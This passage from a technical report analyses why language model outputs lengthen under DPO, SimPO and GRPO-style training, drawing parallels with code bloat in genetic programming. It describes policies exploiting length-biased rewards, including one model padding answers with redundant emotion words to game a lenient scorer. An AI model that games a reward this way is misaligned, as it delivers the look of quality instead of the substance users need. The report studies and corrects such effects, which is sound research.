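To correct the bias, Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the reinforcement learning objective and work through the DPO derivation again. The best policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|) / β). Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

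−log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] + α(|w| − |l|) )

The penalty's plus sign makes sense if the term is read as part of the explanation for the annotator's choice. With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1, so length already accounts for much of the preference and the model learns less from the pair. At the start of training, the pair's weight is about 0.27, compared with 0.5 in standard DPO. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is about 0.73 and the model learns more.

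On the dialogue data, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The corrected version improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO and answers almost half as long. The correction assumes that the same penalty per token suits every prompt, whether it asks for a date or an essay.

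SimPO changes the reward itself. It drops the frozen copy and uses the average log-probability per token:

r(y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y)

Meng and colleagues base a response's reward on its log-probability divided by its length, and training must make the preferred response's reward exceed the other's by a set margin. They divide by length because the sum of log-probabilities falls as text gets longer. Without the division, a model would have to inflate the probability of long text to give a longer preferred response the higher reward. When they removed the division, a Mistral-7B model produced long, repetitive text, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 20.8% to 13.2%.

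Dividing a response's reward by its length assumes that the reward should depend on the average per token, not on the number of tokens. This removes the arithmetic reason for responses to grow, but the annotators' preference for longer answers remains in the data, and the model can still learn it. Gemma-2-9B's responses became 17% longer under SimPO, although its score improved greatly.

### Taking length out of the score

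A more direct approach is to repair the reward model. Chen and colleagues gave theirs two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices, while an extra loss pushes the correlation between the length output and actual length towards 1, and the correlation between the quality output and length towards 0:

length loss = |corr(r_quality, length)| − corr(r_length, length)

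A further term keeps the two outputs from using the same internal features. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on quality alone. The correlation between reward and length dropped to −0.03, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. GPT-4 rated policies trained this way above the baselines at the same length, and eight student raters agreed. An ordinary length penalty with the original reward model helped less.

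The repair was only partial, however. The new reward model was right on 82.4% of pairs when the preferred response was longer, but only 45.4% when it was shorter. Chen and colleagues computed the correlation over batches of responses to different prompts, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the model still tended to favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt. The gap in accuracy may instead arise because good long answers are easier to recognise than good short ones.

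Judges also need correcting, because otherwise a better method can look worse just because its answers are short. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts a model's win rate to reduce the effect of verbosity. Meng and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus, 33.2% to 29.1%, with answers 38% longer. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.5% to 34.4%. *ODIN* instead plots score against length and compares methods at the same length, which shows the trade-off but requires many training runs.

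Developers can also control length during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model. This is harder with a learned reward than with a verifiable one, because the scores are graded and the responses in a group often differ only slightly. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty made the policy shorten its answers at the expense of quality, whatever the penalty's strength, so they multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks with length instead. Weng and colleagues found a problem with multiplying too. In the following invented group of four responses, the rescaled reward is the quality reward divided by 1 + 0.33 × (length / average length), which is Li and colleagues' formula with their chosen strength.

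| Quality reward | Tokens | Advantage from quality | Rescaled reward | Advantage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1,000 | positive | 0.617 | positive |
| 0.80 | 1,400 | positive | 0.547 | negative |
| 0.78 | 800 | negative | 0.617 | positive |
| 0.76 | 800 | negative | 0.601 | positive |

Training would now discourage the second-best response and encourage the worst. If the first two responses had scored 1 as correct and the others 0 as incorrect, no advantage would have changed sign. Weng and colleagues applied the formula to stored groups of real rollouts and found that it reversed the sign of 11.7% of the advantages with graded rewards, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

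The paper's own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes every advantage from quality alone. It then takes the responses with a positive advantage and adds a bonus to those shorter than their average length. In the example, only the first response would get a bonus. The bonus is larger when the responses with a positive advantage are close in quality, and it cannot change the sign of an advantage. The scores below are averages over benchmarks of instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing.

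| Training | Qwen3-4B, tokens | Qwen3-4B, score | GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,792 | 20.5 | 6,571 | 43.0 |
| Quality reward only | 4,207 | 32.0 | 7,199 | 60.3 |
| Li and colleagues' rescaling | 2,824 | 29.2 | 4,780 | 55.1 |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 32.3 | 4,904 | 60.0 |

QGLAS made responses about a third shorter than training on quality alone did, with almost no change in the average score. The responses ended well below their starting length, so QGLAS removed waste that was there before this training as well as the new growth. Instruction following got worse in both models under every kind of training, though the average scores don't show it. This decline has little to do with length, since it also occurred with the quality reward alone, which lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1.

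### Selection for size

In genetic programming terms, a reward model biased towards length is a fitness function that rewards program size. Longer responses become more common because the score directly favours them, so no theory of bloat is needed to explain the growth.

Even a hand-written score can favour longer answers. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions shown in a video. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each one was another chance to match the right answer. The model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words. The researchers tried three penalties on the number of words, and each one ended the problem while lowering the accuracy score by less than one point.

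Classical bloat doesn't require such a flaw. The six unnecessary nodes in the earlier x-squared program add nothing to its fitness, yet programs like it still grow. Evidence that a reward model favours length therefore doesn't support any theory of bloat, and that bias can't explain growth under a verifiable reward.

If direct selection for size is the main cause, removing the bias from the score should stop the growth. Singhal and colleagues tried this by balancing their preference data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, and the trained policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. Simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's responses 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, and responses still grew from 59 tokens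 to 82. Responses therefore grew only where the bias remained, as direct selection predicts, though this comparison covers only two datasets.

Annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which can cover more of a question and give reasons. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when it makes an answer more informative. Balancing the WebGPT data for length cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Either the model had learned little except length, or the balancing also discarded information about which answers people found more useful.

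The results on hard prompts suggest that some of the extra length is useful, but less of it than one would infer from a crude method of length control alone. Li and colleagues' rescaling lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on these prompts from 60.2 to 50.0, while QGLAS shortened the model's responses almost as much on average but lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

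## Does length grow because selection favours it or because the update rule does?

Responses often grow longer under a verifiable reward, even though there is no reward model to favour long answers. One possible reason is selection. Long responses may be right more often, so training makes them more probable. Another is the update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the policy, which may favour length even when long responses receive no more reward than short ones. In genetic programming, the two candidate causes of code growth are selection and crossover, and an exact equation separates their effects.

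### What crossover cannot do alone

Let Φ(ℓ) be the share of the current population that has size ℓ, and p(ℓ) the probability that selection picks a program of that size as a parent. Poli and colleagues give the size evolution equation:

expected change in mean size = Σ_ℓ ℓ × (p(ℓ) − Φ(ℓ))

Suppose half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, so the mean is 20. If selection picks the larger programs 60% of the time, the expected change in the mean is 10 × (−0.1) + 30 × 0.1 = 2 nodes, and the next generation should average 22.

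Crossover does not appear in the equation. When two parents swap branches, one child gains exactly what the other loses. Many systems keep only one of the two children, but the gains and losses still cancel on average if the crossover is symmetric, meaning that the choice of cutting points doesn't depend on which parent came first. Symmetric crossover therefore can't increase average size by itself. Average size can rise only if selection picks large programs more often than their share of the population, or small ones less often.

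The equation doesn't explain why large programs should have an advantage. Removal bias is one reason. It involves children that are bigger than their parents, but this is consistent with the rule because crossover also produces smaller children, which leave the mean size unchanged when averaged with the bigger ones. Suppose the average branch has nine nodes. If crossover replaces a three-node branch with an average one, the child is six nodes bigger than its parent. If it replaces a 15-node branch with an average one, the child is six nodes smaller.

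But the children differ in fitness. Small branches sit low in the tree, where inactive code also tends to be, so the child that lost three nodes is probably as fit as its parent. The child that lost 15 nodes has probably lost something useful. The average size rises only in the next round of selection, which tends to eliminate the smaller, damaged child.

Crossover bias can make programs grow even without inactive code. Each round of crossover produces more tiny, useless programs, many of them single nodes. Selection discards these, so mean program size rises each generation.

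The best direct evidence on removal bias comes from Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*. They found that crossover harmed fitness more when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the added branch mattered much less, which is the difference that removal bias depends on. They also found that single-node mutations increased code growth. These mutations add little or no code themselves, so the growth presumably came from selection, with padded programs surviving the mutations better. Soule and Heckendorn took this as strong evidence for the protection explanation.

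These results support two mechanisms but don't show how much of the growth each one causes. They also predate the crossover bias theory by five years.

### The same accounting for a policy

A language model has no crossover, but similar accounting works for it under a strong simplification. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

Suppose a training step can change the probability of every response independently. It multiplies the probability of response y by 1 + η × w(y), where η is a small step size and w(y) is the weight that the update gives the response, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If L is length and E stands for the average over the policy's responses, the new mean length is E[L × (1 + ηw)] / (1 + ηE[w]). Subtracting the old mean gives

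change in mean length = η × Cov(L, w) / (1 + η × E[w]) ≈ η × Cov(L, w)

The covariance is positive when longer responses tend to get larger weights. The size evolution equation has the same form if selection picks programs in proportion to their fitness. Its right-hand side then equals the covariance of size and fitness divided by mean fitness.

Selection and the update rule both act through the weight w. If w is the advantage alone, length grows only when longer responses earn more reward. If the rule divides the advantage by something that depends on length, the covariance between w and length can be positive even when length and reward are unrelated.

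### Dividing by length

The original GRPO rule does divide by length. Training maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i )

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, |o_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_it compares the probability of token t under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. When an update begins, every ratio equals 1, and the gradient simplifies to

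(1/G) Σ_i (A_i / |o_i|) × ∇ log π(o_i)

since the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response. The weight on each response is therefore its advantage divided by its length.

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard policy gradient does not divide by answer length. Dividing by length pushes short right answers up more strongly than long ones, and pushes long wrong answers down more weakly than short ones. In a group with one right answer of 200 tokens and three equally penalised wrong ones of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the update pushes down each token of the 300-token answer a third as hard as each token of the 100-token answer.

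| Response | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1.73 | +0.0087 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0029 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0019 |

The covariance of length with the plain advantage is zero, so selection alone would leave the mean length unchanged. When the advantage is divided by length, the covariance is about +0.096 and length grows. If we swap the right and wrong answers, so that the group has right answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens and one wrong answer of 200, the covariance is about −0.096 and length shrinks.

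Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides each rollout's loss by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the rollout's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method, using a verifiable reward. Under both, responses grew longer as reward rose. When reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test benchmarks, wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

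The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some of the lengthening came from selection. The extra growth under GRPO is good evidence that the update rule matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives more weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. If the questions it nearly never solves drive growth, removing the division by the standard deviation could reduce length by itself.

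The problem may extend beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO is derived, and all five divided the loss by response length, although the published PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers kept this step from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Does accuracy decide the direction?

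The two small groups above suggest that dividing by length makes responses longer when most answers are wrong and shorter when most are right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) states this rule explicitly. If it held in general, it might explain why researchers disagree, since some train weak models on hard problems and others train strong models on easy ones.

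But the examples are a special case, because the one response graded differently from the others has exactly the average length. If the only right answer had been the 100-token response, the covariance with the divided advantage would be −0.48, and if it had been the 300-token response, the covariance would be +0.29. The covariance averages to zero over the four possible choices of right answer.

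This follows from a formula that Fatemi and colleagues derive for the GRPO advantage. If k of N rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each incorrect one has −√(k/(N − k)). Each correct rollout therefore gets a large advantage when correct rollouts are rare. The advantages always sum to zero across the N rollouts. If p is the share of correct rollouts, the covariances are as follows.

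Plain advantage: √(p(1 − p)) × (mean L of right answers − mean L of wrong answers)

Divided advantage: √(p(1 − p)) × mean L of all answers × (mean 1/L of wrong answers − mean 1/L of right answers)

Accuracy affects only the factor √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are. Because this factor is never negative, accuracy in this idealised model sets the speed of the change in length but not its direction. Under the divided rule, the direction depends heavily on the shortest responses, because 1/L is largest for them. Length grows if most of the very short responses are wrong and shrinks if most are right.

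The result doesn't depend entirely on the assumption that training can reweight each response independently. It also holds for a model with only one adjustable parameter, a fixed probability of stopping after each token. Dividing by length lowers that probability if and only if the average of 1/L is higher among wrong answers than among right ones.

Part of Liu and colleagues' argument still holds under this analysis. Among wrong answers alone, the divided rule always shifts probability towards the longer ones, and among right answers alone, towards the shorter ones. These shifts cancel in the overall mean when right and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths. The shift among wrong answers fits the finding that Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers in particular, but it doesn't explain why GRPO's average length kept rising late in training.

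An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues separates accuracy from the covariance more clearly. They trained reasoning models on three sets of four AIME problems. The starting model's solve rates on the sets were 37.5%, 25% and 16%, so most answers were wrong in every set and the accuracy rule predicts growth under GRPO. Responses instead became shorter under both PPO and GRPO as accuracy improved.

The lengths of right and wrong answers predict this outcome better. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 7,462 tokens when right and 14,269 when wrong. The larger one had a similar gap. These averages pool problems of different difficulty, so the gap within a single problem was probably smaller. But if wrong answers were generally longer within single problems too, both covariance formulas predict that responses will shrink.

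### When right and wrong answers do not balance

The cancellation depends on GRPO comparing each rollout with its own group. Other algorithms can break this cancellation, and a surplus of wrong answers may then increase length.

Fatemi and colleagues show how this can happen in PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial response. It uses those predictions to calculate an advantage for each token. A setting called λ, often 0.95, controls how far the surprise at the end of a response spreads back to earlier tokens. With λ below 1, most of the credit or blame falls on the last few dozen tokens, including the decision to stop. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the average loss per token for a response of T tokens is then roughly proportional to

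−R / (T × (1 − λ))

plus an error that depends on how much the value network's predictions change from token to token. R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the loss is about 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.005 for a 2,000-token one. Long wrong answers therefore cost less. In the covariance model, if every response is wrong and gets a weight of −c/L, with c a positive constant, the covariance of length and weight is c × (E[L] × E[1/L] − 1). This is positive whenever lengths vary, so mean length must rise.

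To test the idea, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses got longer. This is weak evidence, because the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss, whatever made them longer. The growth in length is stronger evidence, because there were no right answers for selection to favour.

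This push should fade if the value network learns to expect failure, because R then approaches zero. The theorem assumes that R keeps the same sign as the reward, so it describes training before that happens.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that when a GRPO rollout has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its end-of-text token reduces the loss. They treat this as a sufficient reason for responses to lengthen. But the theorem covers only one rollout at a time. Training on the correct answers in the same group raises the probability of their end-of-text tokens, and if the loss isn't divided by response length, these increases have the same total weight as the decreases.

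They also object to Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, because a longer response adds terms to the sum over tokens as well as increasing the number that divides it. Liu and colleagues seem to be right on this point, because training follows the gradient of the loss, not its value. The objection is correct for the value, which at the start of an update equals the negative of the advantage at any length. In the gradient, however, the sum over tokens is already part of the log-probability of the response, so the division by length remains as an extra factor.

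Clipping can instead make responses shorter. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) modifies GRPO by clipping whole responses instead of single tokens, but it still divides the gradient by response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that GSPO's usual clipping limits exclude more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update. If nearly all the remaining weights are positive and inversely proportional to length, the covariance between weight and length is negative and responses shrink.

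They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Responses grew under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. When they added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, responses grew under GSPO too. Both GSPO runs used the same loss, so the added data must have caused the growth. They suggest that training favours longer responses when those are more likely to be right. This is selection in the sense used here, although they didn't measure the covariance.

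Their own method, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's contribution by its length to cancel the division.

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average of four mathematics benchmarks | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, average of 2024 and 2025 AIME | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

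The token counts come from a validation set, so they may not exactly match those on the benchmarks. Still, removing the division by length made responses at least 50% longer and improved accuracy. Models trained with GSPO gave shorter responses but also solved fewer problems, so less bloat alone does not explain the difference in length.

### The conflict over token-level loss

Removing the division by length restrained growth in Dr. GRPO but increased it in LUSPO. The same disagreement is sharper in research on token-level loss.

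Token-level loss sums the contributions of all tokens in a group or batch and divides by the total number of tokens. It became popular through DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), they argued that dividing by each response's length gives every token in a long response less influence, which makes it harder to learn from long, complex reasoning. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts token-level loss for a similar reason. It trains a model with brief and long modes, and per-response normalisation would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

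*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that token-level loss is a hidden reward for length regardless of correctness, and recommends per-response normalisation as the fix. Liu and colleagues, in contrast, had blamed per-response normalisation for the growth in length.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest experimental support for the warning. They trained a 104-billion-parameter base model using both kinds of loss. Token-level loss greatly lengthened the reasoning, while per-response normalisation kept its length flat. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's token-level loss also produced consistently longer responses than GRPO, without necessarily improving accuracy.

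Tang and colleagues' formula makes their conflict with Liu and colleagues especially direct. Their version of token-level loss sums over the tokens without dividing by length, which is how Dr. GRPO treats length, apart from a constant. Unlike Dr. GRPO, it keeps the standard deviation.

| Training rule | Each response's divisor | Reported effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Its own length | More growth than Dr. GRPO in Liu and colleagues' runs |
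| Dr. GRPO | A constant | Growth levels off |
| DAPO | Total tokens | Longer responses than GRPO |
| *Ring-Zero*, token-level | None | Strong growth |
| *Ring-Zero*, per-response | Its own length | Flat |
| GSPO | Its own length | Shrinks or grows, depending on the data |
| LUSPO | None, after cancellation | Longer responses than GSPO |

Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to token-level loss giving more credit to longer sequences, but it also gives more blame to long wrong answers. In the covariance model, dividing every response in a group by the same number leaves the weights proportional to the plain advantages. If right and wrong answers have the same average length, credit and blame cancel and mean length does not change. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) makes the related point that token-level loss changes the balance between right and wrong answers only when their average lengths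 differ.

If the model applies, token-level loss lengthened responses in *Ring-Zero* because right answers were longer than wrong ones. This is plausible early in training, since base models tend to write short responses and a longer derivation often helps. Per-response normalisation could still keep length flat, even when right answers are longer on average. For example, if three right answers have 100, 200 and 360 tokens and a wrong one has 180, the right answers average 220 tokens, and the covariance between length and the plain advantage is +17.3. But the shortest response is also right, and dividing the advantage by length gives that response so much weight that the covariance becomes slightly negative, at −0.03.

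In Liu and colleagues' runs, GRPO would lengthen responses more than Dr. GRPO if a disproportionate share of the very short responses were wrong, for instance because a small base model sometimes stopped before attempting the problem. That could explain the rapid growth in length at the start. It does not explain well why length kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly, because training should have removed most of the failed short attempts by then.

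The true covariance of length with reward, unlike accuracy alone, could therefore reconcile the results. Neither group reports the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same question during training, so we can't check whether it does. To test this directly, one could record both covariances at every step under each rule and check which one predicts the next change in length.

Other differences between the experiments may matter just as much. Liu and colleagues used a model about 70 times smaller and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, while Tang and colleagues used such a penalty and a different form of clipping. The loss also affects the size of each update. *VL Norm* (2025) finds that under both GRPO's and DAPO's rules, updates get smaller as responses get longer, which slows learning. If a policy learns less in the same number of steps, its responses may also lengthen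 less.

Tang and colleagues used both rules. They began with token-level loss to encourage long reasoning, fine-tuned the base model on shortened solutions, and then switched to per-response normalisation. During this last phase, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 88.1% to 92.5%, so a rule that restrained length did not prevent further improvement. When they switched, they also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may have helped.

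### Growth on problems already solved

Both explanations so far require a non-zero advantage, but responses also lengthen when the advantage is zero. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected questions for which every sampled answer was right at the start of training. The advantages in such groups of answers are all zero, yet the model's answers to these questions became longer during training.

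Wu and colleagues found the same growth on questions from a test set. This result is stronger because the test questions never contributed to an update, so the model's answers to them could change only because of what it learned from other questions. A training question might occasionally produce a wrong answer later and so regain some influence.

Their explanation is that easy and hard questions share one policy. They counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more common on both kinds of question, and length rose with them, although the growth was greater on hard questions.

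Suppose a model adds a 150-token check to 20% of its answers, on both hard and easy questions. It gets 50% of hard questions right with the check and 30% without, and it always gets easy questions right. Training on the hard questions favours the check and raises its frequency to 60% on both hard and easy questions. Accuracy on hard questions rises from 34% to 42%, while answers to easy questions grow by an average of 60 tokens with no gain in accuracy.

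In this example, selection caused the growth, but it acted on questions other than those where the waste appears. The covariance formula leaves out this effect because its derivation assumes that training can reweight each response independently. The size evolution equation has no comparable gap because, under its conditions, the sizes and selection probabilities in the current population are enough to predict the next generation's mean size.

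Wu and colleagues' word counts show that the two trends occurred together, not that the words caused the growth. Fatemi and colleagues provide evidence from an intervention that shortened responses. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on only eight mathematics problems, chosen to encourage brevity. On a test of thousands of unrelated science and engineering questions, its average response shrank from 2,597 tokens to 821, and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%.

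The growth on solved questions doesn't depend on token-level loss either, since Wu and colleagues used GRPO with per-response normalisation. It also doesn't require reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, also lengthened answers to questions the model could already solve.

When every rollout earns the same reward, the advantage is zero, but GRPO can still update the model because many versions include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When Fatemi and colleagues trained GRPO on four problems that the model never solved, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller penalty, but this can't fully explain the shrinkage, because the starting policy itself should incur no penalty. Wu and colleagues left the penalty out, so it can't explain the growth they saw.

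Tang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call length inertia. They found that answers to simple questions the model got right at the first attempt grew longer throughout training. They attribute this to token-level loss, and say that the model learns to write more tokens as a safer way to get reward. But the reward for a right answer was the same at any length, and Wu and colleagues found the effect without token-level loss.

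Their measurement is also harder to interpret because they appear to have reselected the solved questions during training. As the model improved, harder questions could enter the sample, and those may have needed longer answers. Wu and colleagues fixed their questions at the start, so their result is better evidence that training on some problems lengthens the answers to others.

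## Do longer outputs win because there are more of them?

Wu and colleagues attributed the growth in output length on solved questions to what the model learns from harder ones. The search-space explanation of bloat would predict this growth even without harder questions, because there are far more long right answers than short ones. On this view, outputs can grow without any bias in the reward or the update rule.

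### The argument from numbers

A search scored by a fixed test eventually stops finding improvements. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, pointed out that it then mostly finds programs exactly as good as the ones it already has. A solution usually has many more long versions than short ones, so a search that ignores length will find the long versions more often, and the average program will grow.

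The argument requires the share of good programs to stay roughly constant as size increases. Langdon reports in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that it does, above a threshold size that depends on the problem and the level of fitness. In one of the paper's problems, which uses four two-input operations and six input variables, each extra operation multiplies the number of possible programs by almost 100. Above the threshold, it multiplies the number of good programs by about the same factor.

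Langdon and Poli tested the idea on the Santa Fe ant, a standard problem in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness, and concluded that selection caused the growth. They reached the same conclusion with mutation as the operator, and supported it with Price's theorem, a result from biology that relates the change in an average trait to its covariance with reproductive success. Long programs are just as numerous without selection, so their number alone can't cause bloat.

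Langdon (1998) tried the same problem with simulated annealing, two kinds of hill climbing and a population-based search. Programs bloated under all four methods when the mutation had no length bias. Under a second mutation, called length-neutral, they bloated only in the population-based search. Langdon concluded that bloat had two causes: operators with no length bias tend to sample bigger trees, and long programs in a population usually reproduce more accurately, which is the protection explanation. In these experiments, then, the greater number of long programs mattered only through the way the search sampled candidates.

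The theory also predicts how fast programs should grow, which the protection and removal-bias explanations do not. Random binary trees with m operations have an average depth close to 2√(πm), so a typical tree of depth D has about D²/(4π) operations. In earlier experiments, depth rose by roughly one level per generation. If depth keeps rising at that rate while the population drifts towards the most common tree shape, size should grow with the square of time. For instance, a typical tree would grow from about 800 operations at depth 100 to about 3,200 at depth 200.

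Langdon tested this prediction in runs of up to 600 generations, with programs of up to a million nodes. On a curve-fitting problem, the exponent linking size to time started near 1.0 and rose to 1.9, close to the predicted 2, excluding one of the ten runs, which got stuck on a three-node program. On the six-input multiplexer, a problem in Boolean logic, the exponent reached only 1.5. Langdon attributed this to crossover having almost stopped affecting the very large programs. In some generations every program had the same fitness, so selection could not favor any of them.

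Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran the multiplexer problem for much longer, up to 100,000 generations. Some trees grew to more than 100 million nodes. In one run with a population of 500, the code that affected the output averaged 497 nodes. The trees kept growing after the whole population had reached the maximum score, because crossover still occasionally damaged a program and selection removed it. In a typical run, 90% of the damaged programs had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. This late growth therefore looks more like protection against crossover damage than a result of there being more long programs than short ones.

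It also weakens as the trees grow. In a tree of S nodes, a random cut hits the working code with a probability of about 497/S, so a population of 500 should produce about 500 × 497/S damaged children per generation. That number falls below one once S passes roughly 250,000. Size then drifts up and down, and occasional selection stops it from shrinking to nothing.

Langdon suggested population size times working code size as a loose limit to bloat. For ten extended runs with only 50 programs each, this gives about 25,000 nodes. The median average size was 42,507 nodes, reasonably close for a rough estimate, but maximum tree sizes ranged from 3.6 million to 115 million. At best, the limit is a size that trees tend to return to after growing far beyond it.

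### What replaces the count in a language model

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by 150,000. But a language model doesn't sample uniformly from them, so the average length of its responses depends on how likely it is to stop after each token, not on the size of the vocabulary. The number of long responses matters only if training spreads probability more evenly over them, which depends on what developers add to the reward. The results below for three training objectives are this report's own derivations.

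Suppose a question has one short right answer, 1,000 long right answers and one wrong answer. The starting model gives the short right answer a probability of 20%, the long ones a total of 10%, split equally, and the wrong one 70%. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The table shows the result of training if the penalty or bonus is weak enough for the wrong answer's probability to vanish.

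| Training objective | Short right answer | All long right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 67% | 33% |
| Reward with an entropy bonus | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Reward alone, reweighting each answer independently | 67% | 33% |
| Reward alone, gradient ascent on one score per answer, stopped at 95% accuracy | 88% | 7% |

**KL penalty.** The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), as it was with a learned reward. For two answers with equal rewards the exponential cancels, which leaves

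π*(y) / π*(y′) = π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)

The short answer stays twice as likely as all the long ones together, however many there are. Average length can still change as the wrong answer becomes less likely, but for each question it only moves towards the average length of the starting model's right answers, never past it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an identity that helps explain what offsets the greater number of long responses. The negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its responses under the starting model. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, so it favours long responses because there are more of them. The log-probability term favours short responses, since every extra token can only lower a response's probability, and the two effects balance at the optimum.

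The pressure towards short responses is strong when nothing opposes it. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained to maximise raw log-probability quickly began to give much shorter and much less accurate responses.

A strong KL penalty may preserve the original mix of right answers, though the evidence is indirect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.3 scored 0.93 for solution diversity on one task, compared with 0.91 before training. But the same penalty held back learning on a mathematical task, where the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replays earlier solutions.

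**Entropy bonus.** If the objective is the reward plus β times the entropy of the whole response distribution, the best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). The starting model's probabilities have no effect on this policy. Every right answer is equally likely, so the chance of a right answer having a given length depends only on how many right answers have that length. If that number grows by just 1% with each extra token, over 99% of right answers fall within 500 tokens of the length cap, provided the cap is much higher than 500.

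Wrong answers are far more numerous still. With β at 0.001, each right answer is e^1000 times as likely as each wrong one, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than e^1000 strings of 84 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With a cap of several thousand tokens, the best policy under this objective would write random text until it reached the cap.

When reward depends only on correctness, any policy that gives only right answers earns the maximum, however long those answers are. If training reweights each answer independently, as in the covariance model of the previous section, equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds.

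Gradient ascent need not be so neutral. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage, then

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

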